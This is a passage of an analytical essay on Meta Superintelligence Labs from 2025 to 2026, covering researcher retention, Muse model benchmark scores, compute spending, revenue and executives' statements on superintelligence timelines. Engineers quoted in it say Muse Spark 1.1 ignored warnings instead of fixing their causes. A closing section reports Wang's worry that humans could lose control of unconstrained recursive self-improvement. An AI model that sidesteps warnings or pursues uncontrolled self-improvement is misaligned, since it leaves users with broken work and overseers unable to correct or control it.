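A group from Virtue AI, an AI security startup, stayed for an even shorter time, joining in June 2026 and being let go by early October. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, as saying that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". He blamed clashing work styles and said the division remained focused on safety and frontier risk. Virtue had previously worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and a US government standards agency, so its staff presumably knew how other organisations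 tested their models. Meta may have had other safety staff, and four months is too short a trial to show what it thought of safety work in general, though a company that expected to build superintelligence within two or three years would seem to need people with this experience badly.

### How many stayed

Calculating a retention rate requires knowing everyone who joined and which of them were still there on a given date. The well-known departures are not enough, because they are a biased sample. Newspapers report that Tulloch has left but rarely that a less famous engineer has stayed. Famous researchers also receive more offers from competitors, so they may leave more often than their colleagues. But lesser-known recruits can leave without press coverage, so the number of known departures is only a minimum.

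Nolan's figures from SignalFire, 64% retention at Meta and 80% at Anthropic, give a rough sense of scale. Of 50 recruits, 18 would have left at Meta's rate and 10 at Anthropic's, so a few famous exits are compatible with either rate. The figures describe each company's workforce before the hiring spree, not a small group on exceptional pay.

The eleven researchers Zuckerberg named in his June 2025 memo would be a fairer sample, because he chose the names before anyone knew who would leave. By November 2026, at least one, Bansal, had left.

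Other laboratories were losing well-known people too. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google had lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines that summer, the fourth of its co-founders to go in a year. Axios also wrote that several of Meta's prized recruits had left quickly, some for OpenAI. Two prominent departures in the autumn of 2026 therefore do not show that Meta was unusually bad at keeping people.

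Some researchers had reasons to move that had little to do with their employer. Axios found that some wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Others wanted to secure their money while they could, because they worried that AI would soon automate much of their work and weaken their bargaining position. A researcher with that worry expects AGI soon, and may leave Meta for that reason.

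### What the pause and the cuts say about Zuckerberg's beliefs

The pause and the cuts have at least three possible explanations. Zuckerberg may have become less confident that superintelligence was near or that Meta could build it. He may have paused hiring because the team was complete. Or he may have decided that a small group of exceptional people would do better than a large division.

Zuckerberg protected TBD Lab, the most expensive part of the project per person, and kept hiring for it. He also let Meta plan for up to twice as much capital expenditure in 2026. Both decisions would be surprising if he had stopped believing in AI.

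Suppose an observer in October 2025 thought there was a 30% chance that Zuckerberg had lost faith in the project. If the hiring pause was 1.5 times as likely if he had, it would raise the odds from 30:70 to 45:70, or about 39%. If sparing TBD Lab from the job cuts and continuing to hire for it was four times as likely if he had not lost faith, the odds would then fall to about 11:70, or 14%. These ratios are guesses, and the calculation treats the two pieces of evidence as independent. But with any reasonable ratios, the decision to spare TBD Lab is stronger evidence than the pause, even though the pause attracted more attention.

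A completed team would explain why Meta stopped hiring in August 2025, almost exactly when it reached the 50 people Zuckerberg had reportedly wanted. It explains the following year less well, because Meta went on to hire Tulloch, Kumar, Gross and Metz. Some of these later recruits may have replaced people who left, which would be more likely if the number of people in TBD Lab held steady over time. A rising number would suggest that Meta had never considered the team complete.

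The October cuts are most consistent with a bet on a few people. They match Zuckerberg's argument for small teams, and Wang gave much the same reason in his memo. But in May 2026, as part of another round of layoffs and restructuring, Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to create tasks for reinforcement learning, according to Kan and colleagues. Each task consists of a job for a model to attempt, such as fixing a fault in a program, and a way to check the result. Assigning that many engineers, five times the number of people who lost their jobs in October, seems to contradict a bet on a few people.

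The two decisions are compatible if Zuckerberg's preference for small teams applied only to the people who design and train the models. Thousands of engineers can write separate tasks without getting in each other's way. Meta seems to have relied on a few people to make the main decisions and a great many to supply them with data. If so, the number of jobs in the AI division is a poor measure of how strongly Zuckerberg believed in the project, because he could cut hundreds of people from one part and add thousands to another in pursuit of the same goal.

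In a July 2026 article, Kan and colleagues were optimistic about Meta but said they would be much less so if it signed a long-term deal to sell its compute with no way to reclaim it, disbanded the group of 3,000 engineers, or let its top researchers walk away. They suggested that any one of these could be "tantamount to a death sentence" for the division. They also put Tulloch first among Meta's notable recent hires and counted Bansal among the big names of the original group. Both men left within five months. It is harder to judge whether Meta let them walk away. If it made large counteroffers and they left anyway, its resolve had not weakened, but its money was no longer enough to keep them. If it made no serious attempt to keep them, Kan and colleagues would have reason to think that Zuckerberg's commitment was fading.

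## April to November 2026: the models the new team built and where they rank

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. By mid-October it had added three updates, a small open-weight model, a personal assistant and a larger model called Muse Wonder.

The most useful independent measure of these models is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. The index is a weighted average of results on tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests, so scores are comparable only within the same version of the index. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 at its highest setting when it launched in September. Artificial Analysis now lists it at 37, after later changes to the index.

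### Muse Spark

Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). A 31 May copy of the same version of the index, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57, so Meta was about five points behind the best model.

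People could use Muse Spark on meta.ai and in the Meta AI app. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that Meta also offered selected users a private preview of the API, which lets developers build the model into their own software. Muse Spark was the first Meta language model whose weights the company did not publish.

Muse Spark's results were uneven, and Fortune (2026) called them competitive but not dominant. The model scored 42.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while its main competitors scored about 76, according to a summary on daily.dev. It led on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions. Fortune also reported that Meta was using Muse Spark to check its new design and training methods before building larger models, so its results may understate what the team could do.

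Meta also told VentureBeat that Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, the new team had both improved Meta's methods and used more chips. But Maverick was a year old by then, and other labs had also become more efficient.

### Four months of updates

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July. Meta claimed that it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, nine points behind Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Muse Spark 1.1*). The original Muse Spark scored 43 on this newer version of the index.

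The new version also made Meta's position in April look worse. GPT-5.4 scored 51 on it, eight points more than the original Muse Spark. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 56.8 on the old version, where it led Muse Spark by only about five points.

Muse Spark 1.1 was free in the Meta AI app. Developers in the United States could join a waiting list for Meta's first paid API, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. In a July comparison by Artificial Analysis, the model cost about $0.26 per task in the index, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. A low price is a sensible way to sell a model that isn't the best, and Meta could afford it.

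Some of the improvement came from caution. On a test of factual knowledge, Muse Spark 1.1 made up far fewer answers than its predecessor because it declined more questions. Declining a question is more useful than inventing an answer, but the later models' factual recall did not improve. The share of questions answered correctly fell slightly, from 45% to 41%, and Artificial Analysis found that it fell again, to 38%, in the next update.

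That next update, Muse Spark 1.2, came out on 5 August and scored 54, while Claude Opus 5 had 61, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. A day later Artificial Analysis corrected some tests and changed the models that grade the answers. This raised Muse Spark 1.2's score by 2.7 points, almost as much as Meta had gained between 1.1 and 1.2, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

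On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that can run on a personal computer. Artificial Analysis added it to its tests the same day. The release showed that Meta was still publishing some open models, but Glimmer competes with other small models and has little bearing on how Meta's best models compare with its rivals'.

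Muse Spark 1.3 came much closer to the leaders on 2 September. Artificial Analysis gave it 62 at its highest setting, which lets the model work longest on each problem, but Meta offered that setting only to partners. The best setting available to everyone else scored 61. Only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 ranked higher, and Opus 5 had scored 63 in August.

### The Muse agent and Muse Wonder

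On 8 September Meta launched the Muse agent in the United States. It fills in web forms, watches prices, reserves tickets and manages calendars. It has no score on the index because it is a product built on a model. In the interview that Huxiu published, Wang told Senra that his team had listed more than a hundred things a good personal agent should do and set a minimum standard for each. Many trial versions of the model passed about 80 and failed about 20. A specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3 was the first to pass them all.

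Muse Wonder followed on 12 October in two versions. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports index scores of 56 for Muse Wonder Full and 52 for Muse Wonder. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53.

Meta offered Muse Wonder to developers through its API but limited the Full version to subscribers to Muse Code, its programming tool, according to Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder*. So a company building on the API got a model six points behind the leader. The launch was less misleading than Llama 4's, since Meta said which version was which, but Meta's best scores still came from a version that many customers couldn't use.

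Meta also published its own results, in which Muse Wonder Full came first on the Personal Superintelligence Index, scoring 59.1 to Claude Opus 5.5's 55.2, and third on a medical test. A developer can choose which tests to publish, so the scores from Artificial Analysis are better evidence.

| Model | Date (2026) | Index version | Score | Best model then | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | 4.0 | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 | 5 |
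| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 4.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 4.1 | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, partners only | 2 September | Probably 4.1.1 | 62 | At least 63 | At least 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, open to others | 2 September | Probably 4.1.1 | 61 | At least 63 | At least 2 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | 4.3 | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | 4.3 | 52 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 6 |

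The value of a point differs between versions, so it helps to measure the gap in time as well. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 only equalled GPT-5.4, which was already available when Meta launched Muse Spark three months earlier. In October, Muse Wonder Full beat Claude Fable 5.1, which had been one of the two best models on 2 September. By this measure, Meta was at least three months behind in July and about six weeks or less behind in October.

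### SemiAnalysis's forecast

Kan and colleagues published their assessment of Meta on 9 July, the day Muse Spark 1.1 came out. They thought Muse Spark was arguably a step backwards from Llama 3, which had been the best open model when it came out. Muse Spark was closed and still did worse on most tests than two open models of the same period, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The index partly supports them. On version 4.0, Kimi K2.6 scored 54, two points more than Muse Spark, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 51.5, about the same as Muse Spark.

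They had also tried Muse Spark 1.1 before its release and judged it roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at general work with tools. Some of their engineers complained that it ignored warnings instead of fixing what caused them and misused its tool for editing files. They had no plans to move any of their own work to it.

Yet they were optimistic, because they cared more about how fast Meta was improving than where it stood. They thought a frontier model requires data, talent and compute, and that Meta was the only company besides the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, on track to be world class in all three. Even if things went well, they did not expect Meta to catch up with those two until the end of 2026.

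Judging by the October scores, this was about right for Anthropic and slightly too cautious for OpenAI. Muse Wonder Full was two points behind Anthropic's best model and three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, with two and a half months of the year left. But both margins are about the size of the change the new grading produced in August. Kan and colleagues were also judging how well the models did real work, and a high average on tests doesn't guarantee that engineers would switch to Muse Wonder.

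The index could also underrate Meta's models. Artificial Analysis describes it as primarily text-based and in English, and tests visual reasoning separately. In the interview *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg said that Wang had focused from the start on models that handle images and video well, because people use Meta's products for images and video.

The October ranking can't be used for late November because Artificial Analysis had by then moved its index to version 5, which combines nine tests. Raschka, who keeps a record of the index, dates the change to around 1 November.

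### Chips, data centres and 3,000 engineers

The new researchers had far more resources than the Llama 4 team. Meta expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice its 2025 total. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, when its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion.

In July Meta was building five sites that would each draw more than a gigawatt, according to Kan and colleagues: Prometheus in Ohio, Hyperion in Louisiana, and others in El Paso, Iowa and Indiana. Hyperion had 1.5 gigawatts under construction at once. Prometheus was already partly running, and Meta trained Muse Wonder there.

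Prometheus consists of 27 data centres on six campuses, one of them at least 75 kilometres from the rest. Chips working on the same training run must constantly exchange results, and distance slows this exchange. A signal takes 1 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) within one part of a data centre, but light in a glass fibre needs about 500 microseconds to travel 100 kilometres, and no engineering can shorten that. Kan and colleagues therefore expected Meta to keep the initial training of a model in one region and spread reinforcement learning over several, because in that stage distant chips can work on tasks separately and send their results later.

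They projected that Meta would have more AI compute than OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, though much of it would be used to select posts and advertisements. Meta's training compute was still comparable to each competitor's when they counted only the sites they thought it had set aside for the superintelligence division.

Meta was also making more of its own training data. In May it assigned 3,000 engineers to write reinforcement learning tasks, including 70% of its new graduates and many senior staff. For comparison, Mercor, one of the largest companies selling such data, recorded 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter, or about 4,800 people working full time.

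A good task is hard to write because it must be difficult enough to teach the model something, but not so difficult that the model never earns a reward. Mechanize, another data company, expects an engineer earning more than $400,000 a year to produce one good task a week, and laboratories pay $5,000 or more for a decent one. If Meta's engineers cost $400,000 each and worked at that rate, Meta would be spending $1.2 billion a year on tasks it could buy for about $750 million at $5,000 each. That makes sense only if Meta's tasks are better than average or the market could not supply so many. On these figures, the engineers may have cost more than all the famous recruits, whose pay would come to $750 million a year if 15 of them had $200 million packages.

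Meta also began recording its employees' screens, typing and mouse movements. Kan and colleagues explain that tasks based on such recordings are less contrived because they reflect real office work. Thousands of recordings of people doing the same job can also help a model write the checklist for grading that job. After employees objected, Meta strengthened the privacy rules and let them pause the recording for half an hour.

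The engineers started in late May, too late to have worked on Muse Spark and probably too late to have contributed much to 1.1. They could have contributed more to the later updates. Artificial Analysis found that Muse Spark 1.2 had become much better at multi-step office tasks, the kind of work such training should help with.

### Compute per researcher

Zuckerberg had promised the new team more compute per researcher than any other lab had, but Meta did not publish the number of researchers on the team or their share of its chips.

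Wang told Senra that fewer than 200 people built the Muse agent over seven months, which is the closest available figure to a headcount. It doesn't give the size of the core model team, because it includes product staff and counts only those who worked on the agent. Huxiu, in its own summary of the interview, says that more than 200 researchers report directly to Wang.

If Meta had 200 researchers and capital expenditure of $140 billion, the middle of its range, that would be $700 million per researcher. If only a quarter of the money went to frontier models, the figure would be $175 million. Also counting the 3,000 engineers who write training tasks as researchers would lower it by a factor of 16, to about $11 million. Neither of the last two figures shows whether Meta had more resources per researcher than OpenAI or Anthropic. If Kan and colleagues are right that the three companies had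 similar training compute, Meta had more per researcher only if its team was smaller.

### Users and revenue

The Muse agent quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. Witman cites an estimate by Sensor Tower, which tracks app downloads, that it was downloaded more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. On 21 October Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That is a strong start for a product six weeks old, but Meta did not give a number of active users, and some of those people may have tried it once and never returned.

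Compute limited Muse's growth. Zuckerberg said it would take time to offer Muse in other countries because of the computing it requires, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026) quotes Li as warning that expanding the user base "will require significant investment". She also expected Meta to use compute more than ten times as efficiently over the following year.

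Meta did not report revenue from Muse separately. Its apps brought in $1.10 billion of revenue from sources other than advertising in the third quarter, 59% more than a year earlier, when there were no Muse products. If Meta records Muse sales in that category and the older businesses in it did not shrink, Muse brought in at most about $0.4 billion, or 0.6% of Meta's revenue. The agent was available for only three weeks of the quarter, so this shows little about what it might eventually earn.

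AI was already making money for Meta through advertising. TheWrap reports Meta's claim that better advertising models and AI-based analysis of users had raised clicks on Facebook advertisements by 8.3%. Meta was doing this kind of work long before it hired the new researchers. An early trial on Instagram was closer to the new team's work. It used language models to understand what people like, and it raised one measure of advertising results by 1%.

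### What the hires contributed

In June 2025 Zuckerberg told his staff he wanted to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Muse Wonder Full came fifteen and a half months later. Given how far behind Meta was after Llama 4, that is close to what he promised. Meta was a much stronger competitor in October 2026 than when it made the offers.

Nobody can observe what Meta would have done without the hires, and the company changed its researchers, chips, data and organisation within the same two years. With its old team, it would still have had Prometheus, and it could still have assigned 3,000 engineers to write tasks and studied Chinese laboratories' open models.

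Other companies offer only a rough comparison, because they differ from Meta in too many ways to show what its researchers were worth. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was within three points of the leader, while Meta was nine behind. Kan and colleagues describe Chinese laboratories as short of compute, so a company could get close to the frontier without a budget like Meta's. They also say that Microsoft wasted an early lead in AI programming tools despite its access to OpenAI's technology, which suggests that money and a head start are not enough.

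Meta's history is better evidence that the people mattered, because the company had plenty of chips in early 2025 and Llama 4 was still disappointing. Patel and colleagues traced Behemoth's problems to decisions that experienced researchers might have avoided. The old team would therefore probably have been further behind in October 2026, perhaps by many months.

It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the recruits with the largest packages. Good researchers and chips make each other more valuable, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. The hires also affected the other inputs, since Kan and colleagues credit Wang with leading the effort to record employees' work. And Meta might have done almost as well with people who cost $10 million a year instead of $50 million, as long as they had trained a frontier model before and someone had the authority to settle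 their disagreements.

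## 2026: what Meta's leaders said about when superintelligence comes and who wins

In July 2025 Zuckerberg told Meta to act as if superintelligence would be ready in two or three years. He and Wang said much more about the subject in 2026, after Meta had hired its researchers and committed to its data centres. These later statements are a poor guide to what Zuckerberg believed in the summer of 2025, because he had seen another year of progress by then. They are still a useful check on whether he hired and spent in a hurry because he expected superintelligence soon. That would be hard to maintain if he had written in 2026 that it was twenty years away.

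### "In the next few years"

Zuckerberg published a column in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026 and a 6,500-word essay on 10 August. Chan and Ortutay (2026) summarised the essay as imagining a future in which everyone has an all-knowing AI agent. Zuckerberg predicted in *The Future is for Everyone* that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years".

His planning window from July 2025 would end in July 2028. "The next few years", counted from August 2026, could mean 2028 or 2031, so his expected date may have slipped or stayed the same. He did sound more certain. In 2025 he had said there was "a shot" at early superintelligence, and now he wrote that people "will be able to" use it.

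He may also have been lowering the standard for superintelligence, which would allow it to arrive sooner. In 2025 he had defined it as surpassing human intelligence "in every way". Some of the essay's examples suggest something that powerful, such as AI that spends weeks or months testing its own scientific hypotheses. But in others his agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients, which doesn't require AI that surpasses people at nearly everything.

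*Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) grouped the essay with the manifestos that AI executives write to establish their company's place in the field. Four weeks after the essay, Meta launched its Muse agent, which is very similar to the product the essay describes. Zuckerberg gave up nothing by making the prediction, and it is too vague for anyone to hold him to it, so it is weak evidence of when he expects superintelligence.

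### Opposing a slowdown

Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg says U.S. should accelerate AI development, not restrict it* carries an interview he gave the Journal at the time of the column, when the Trump administration was introducing a voluntary 30-day review of new models. Zuckerberg said that 30 or 60 days was "quite a meaningful amount of time" because the field was moving so quickly. It was meaningful for Meta, which was at least three months behind the best models in July. But a chief executive worried about competitors would care about a two-month delay even if superintelligence were thirty years away.

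By September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for an industry-wide slowdown. Zuckerberg disagreed. On 15 September he said that competition and liability already gave each company enough reason to act on safety by itself, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) adds that he thought a company could pause its own development over safety concerns.

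His opposition is weak evidence about his timelines, since Amodei and Altman presumably wanted to slow down because they thought very powerful AI was close. He disagreed with them about the danger. Búsqueda's *Zuckerberg afirma que Meta ya alcanzó “frontera” de IA*, a Spanish version of an October interview with the Financial Times, reports that he would not estimate the probability of AI causing mass destruction. He thought developers could build AI responsibly with normal safety measures, and he rejected the idea that it would simply act on its own. He also expected Meta's progress to feel much faster from then on.

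In July, Zuckerberg had an obvious commercial motive to oppose limits on the speed of development because, as the Journal's article pointed out, they could have locked in the leads of Anthropic and OpenAI. By October Meta had nearly caught up and that motive was much weaker, but he hadn't changed his position. This makes it more likely that he meant what he said. However, Meta was by then spending up to $145 billion a year on capital projects, and a slowdown could have delayed the return on that money.

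### Paying before seeing the models

On 12 October, the day Meta launched Muse Wonder, Zuckerberg and Wang appeared on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was preparing to write a cheque for "$100 billion, $200 billion". He said "We haven't seen the models yet" and remembered asking Wang whether he was sure it would work.

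Wang said he could give only a "vibe report" on the team's direction and that it was "not clear at all that it was going to work", according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*. He was unsure partly because Zuckerberg had decided to start from scratch after Llama 4. The new team had no earlier model to be judged by, and its first, Muse Spark, was still months from release.

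Susan Li, the finance chief, was worried too. Wang said she took him aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii to tell him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". He also recalled her saying that "this model has to work" (both quoted in Witman). In his account, she was concerned about whether the model would be good and said nothing about when superintelligence would arrive.

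Wang was recalling a private conversation from ten months earlier. A finance chief would probably warn any executive with such a large budget, so the warning shows little about what Li thought of superintelligence. But it suggests that she did not expect advertising to cover the cost easily if the models failed. Her remarks to investors about Meta's flexibility in ordering and using servers were compatible with the warning, but they had made the risk sound more manageable and gave little idea of how worried she reportedly was.

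The amount Meta spent gives a rough idea of how much Zuckerberg needed to expect to gain from success. The table shows the gain at which the spending would break even, assuming that failure would have lost all the money. For scale, Búsqueda puts Meta's market value in October 2026 at $1.8 trillion.

| Probability of success | Gain needed to justify $100 billion | Gain needed to justify $200 billion | As a share of Meta's market value |
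|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $133 billion | $267 billion | 7% to 15% |
| 50% | $200 billion | $400 billion | 11% to 22% |
| 25% | $400 billion | $800 billion | 22% to 44% |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | 56% to 111% |

If Zuckerberg thought the new team had an even chance of success, the gain he needed to expect from success to justify the spending was at most about a fifth of Meta's value. That is a very large gain, but Meta could achieve it without a monopoly on superintelligence. He would have needed to expect a gain on the scale of a monopoly only if he thought the project would probably fail. Any money Meta could recover by using the chips for advertising would reduce the gain needed in either case.

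The two men told this story on the day the project seemed to have succeeded, and people who have won a bet tend to exaggerate the odds against them. Executives whose $100 billion project has just failed rarely go on a podcast to describe how uncertain they were. But the admission was awkward for Meta, whose shares had fallen 8% in the summer after it reported its lowest free cash flow in years. Meta probably did commit the money with serious doubts about its own team. If so, the scale of the spending shows how much Zuckerberg wanted a frontier model, not how confident he was of getting one.

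### Will one company take everything?

Collison's episode has a chapter titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all". Zuckerberg makes his fullest written argument about who should control superintelligence in his August essay. He starts from the claim that people disagree about what makes a good life and that there is "no single objective answer", so a single AI can't serve everyone by acting on one idea of what is good. In July he told the New York Times that it was "literally impossible" for one benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once, according to TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*.

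Zuckerberg therefore argued that each person should direct their own superintelligence, so that people can keep each other and large institutions in check. *Кожна людина повинна отримати свій персональний ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of his Journal column from Головне в Україні, gives his example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice could become fairer and more efficient. He concluded that a balance of power between many users is a better foundation for safety than trusting one careful institution.

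This is a reasonable argument against letting one AI, or a few experts, decide what is best for humanity, but it doesn't show that many companies will share the profits. Both sides in the lawsuit could rent their lawyers from Meta. Billions of people have their own Facebook profiles, with different friends and opinions, but Meta collects the advertising revenue from all of them. Similarly, each Muse user gets a personal agent, but Meta makes the model behind it.

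In the essay, Zuckerberg also asks whether superintelligence will be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions". He would have had less need to write 6,500 words against centralization if he were confident that the market would spread superintelligence widely without help. He may have been worried mainly about governments, which could restrict access even in a competitive market.

There are better reasons to expect several winners. In October the best models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google scored within five points of each other on Artificial Analysis' index. Companies can also specialise. Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that his competitors focused on automating knowledge work while Meta focused on personal uses, though Búsqueda notes that Meta also planned to sell its best models directly to businesses. And a company can profit from AI without selling it. Zuckerberg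 told Collison that superintelligence would help Meta "run the company better", but Meta could have rented good models for that from Anthropic or OpenAI. His better reason for building them was that a personal agent needs a particular mix of skills, such as understanding video.

Zuckerberg also had plenty to gain from denying that AI is winner-take-all. In July Meta was well behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and investors have little reason to fund a company that is well behind in a winner-take-all market. Large technology companies also prefer not to tell competition authorities that they expect a monopoly. He would probably have said the same thing whatever he believed, so his denial is very weak evidence of his beliefs.

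### Does the pay imply expected monopoly profits?

Some people might infer from the 2025 pay offers that Zuckerberg did expect a monopoly. If the first company to build superintelligence captures nearly all the profit, second place is worth very little, so it makes sense to pay almost anything for a researcher who could decide the race.

But a researcher can be worth just as much when companies share the market. Matt Deitke's reported $250 million package is 0.025% of a hypothetical $1 trillion in total profit from superintelligence. If one company takes all of that profit, hiring him pays off if he raises Meta's chance of being that company by 0.025 percentage points. If several companies divide it, he needs to raise Meta's share by the same amount. Competition would probably lower prices and shrink the total, but even if it cut the profit by 90%, he would only need to raise Meta's share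 by 0.25 percentage points. Football clubs pay their best players enormous sums for a similar reason, although no club takes all of the league's income.

In a winner-take-all market, moving from fifth place to second is worth almost nothing, so a company that is behind should either try to overtake everyone or give up, whereas in a shared market each step forward brings in some money. In his June 2025 staff memo, Zuckerberg set the goal of getting "to the frontier", which several companies can reach at once. In October 2026 he was still saying that Meta had to be at the frontier to deliver its products. The memo is better evidence than the 2026 statements because he wrote it while he was still hiring. It suggests he thought it was worth having one of the best models even if competitors had them too. He may also have seen reaching the frontier as the first step towards overtaking everyone.

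Meta's plans for making money from Muse give mixed evidence. Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* reports that Meta would sell subscriptions to heavy users and "take a very small cut" of the purchases the agent makes. If the cut were 1%, Meta would need $1 trillion of purchases a year to bring in $10 billion, a 10% return on $100 billion before running costs. Those purchases would average $100,000 a year for each of the 10 million accounts Muse had in October, or $1,000 each for a billion users. The plan can therefore work without monopoly prices, but it needs a very large share of the people who use such agents.

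Meta was trying to get that share. It gave each user up to 100 million free tokens a week, and startups with similar products had no advertising business to fund such an offer. But Meta has always given its products away, and a latecomer needs low prices in any market, so the offer doesn't necessarily mean that Meta expected one or two agents to dominate and planned to raise its cut later. In a Stripe interview the previous year, Zuckerberg had said that no one company would do everything in advertising. Meta makes over $80 billion a year in profit in that market alongside many other companies, so he could expect to earn a great deal from AI without expecting Meta to be the only winner.

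### Wang's essay of 22 November

On 22 November Wang published an essay on X that was much more urgent than anything Zuckerberg had written. According to TheWrap, he opened with "Superintelligence is arriving" and wrote that he believes what humanity does over the next year will have "great consequence" for the future.

The essay came after Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with help from Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians were still examining the proof, but independent experts considered it almost certainly valid, according to a Scientific American report cited by The Free Press Journal.

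Wang argued that the Riemann Hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised. He considers AI research less demanding, so he expects models that can help prove the hypothesis to be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that they would then be "clearly superhuman at improving themselves". Wang thinks models now have enough intelligence but still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

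The weak point is the comparison between mathematics and AI research. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can find out quickly and cheaply whether it has succeeded. An AI researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, which is slow and expensive. Behemoth's failure, as Patel and colleagues describe it, had more to do with poor testing and management than with the difficulty of the problem. Wang listed experimentation among the remaining gaps, but it may be a much larger gap than he implied. Alpoge also worked with Claude, so the proof doesn't show what the model could have done alone.

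Wang gave no date for superintelligence. He wrote that the coming year's choices would matter, which could be true even if superintelligence were still several years away. But his example suggests a rough date. He recalled that OpenAI's o3 began solving the hardest problems in a high-school mathematics competition in December 2024, and that models took the next two years to acquire the practical skills that made them useful for coding and office work. If practical skills lag behind the Riemann proof by the same two years, models would surpass people across most fields around the end of 2028. That is slightly later than the window Zuckerberg gave in July 2025, though one earlier case is weak evidence for a forecast.

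The essay is better evidence of Wang's beliefs than most executives' statements, because he based his argument on a competitor's achievement. But Wang, as head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, also benefits when people think superintelligence is close, since it makes his division more important and its budget easier to defend. He acknowledged in a follow-up post that leaders of other laboratories had already made many of the same points. Because he was responding to a two-day-old proof, the essay is almost no evidence of what he or Zuckerberg expected when Meta made its offers in 2025.

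### Control and compute

Wang also warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of it if it were "fully unconstrained". He criticised the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe, and said the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal observed that he did not say whether Meta was on that path.

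Zuckerberg sounded less worried than Wang. In August he complained that other AI developers' public statements were "filled with doom", and in October he was still talking about normal safety measures. He could still agree with Wang that unconstrained self-improvement would be dangerous, because his confidence depends on developers building carefully.

If Wang is right that AI will soon automate AI research, a company with a small lead could widen it by using its better model to improve faster than everyone else. That is probably the most plausible way for AI to become winner-take-all, and similar scores in October 2026 wouldn't rule it out. But a shortage of compute for experiments would slow the leader down, and several companies would have enough compute to follow.

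The day after the essay, Wang wrote that Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to devote "the vast majority of compute towards serving people and customers" and not towards recursive self-improvement (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces the post). The request included no figure and no means of enforcement. A small share of a very large amount of compute could still support a great deal of self-improvement research.

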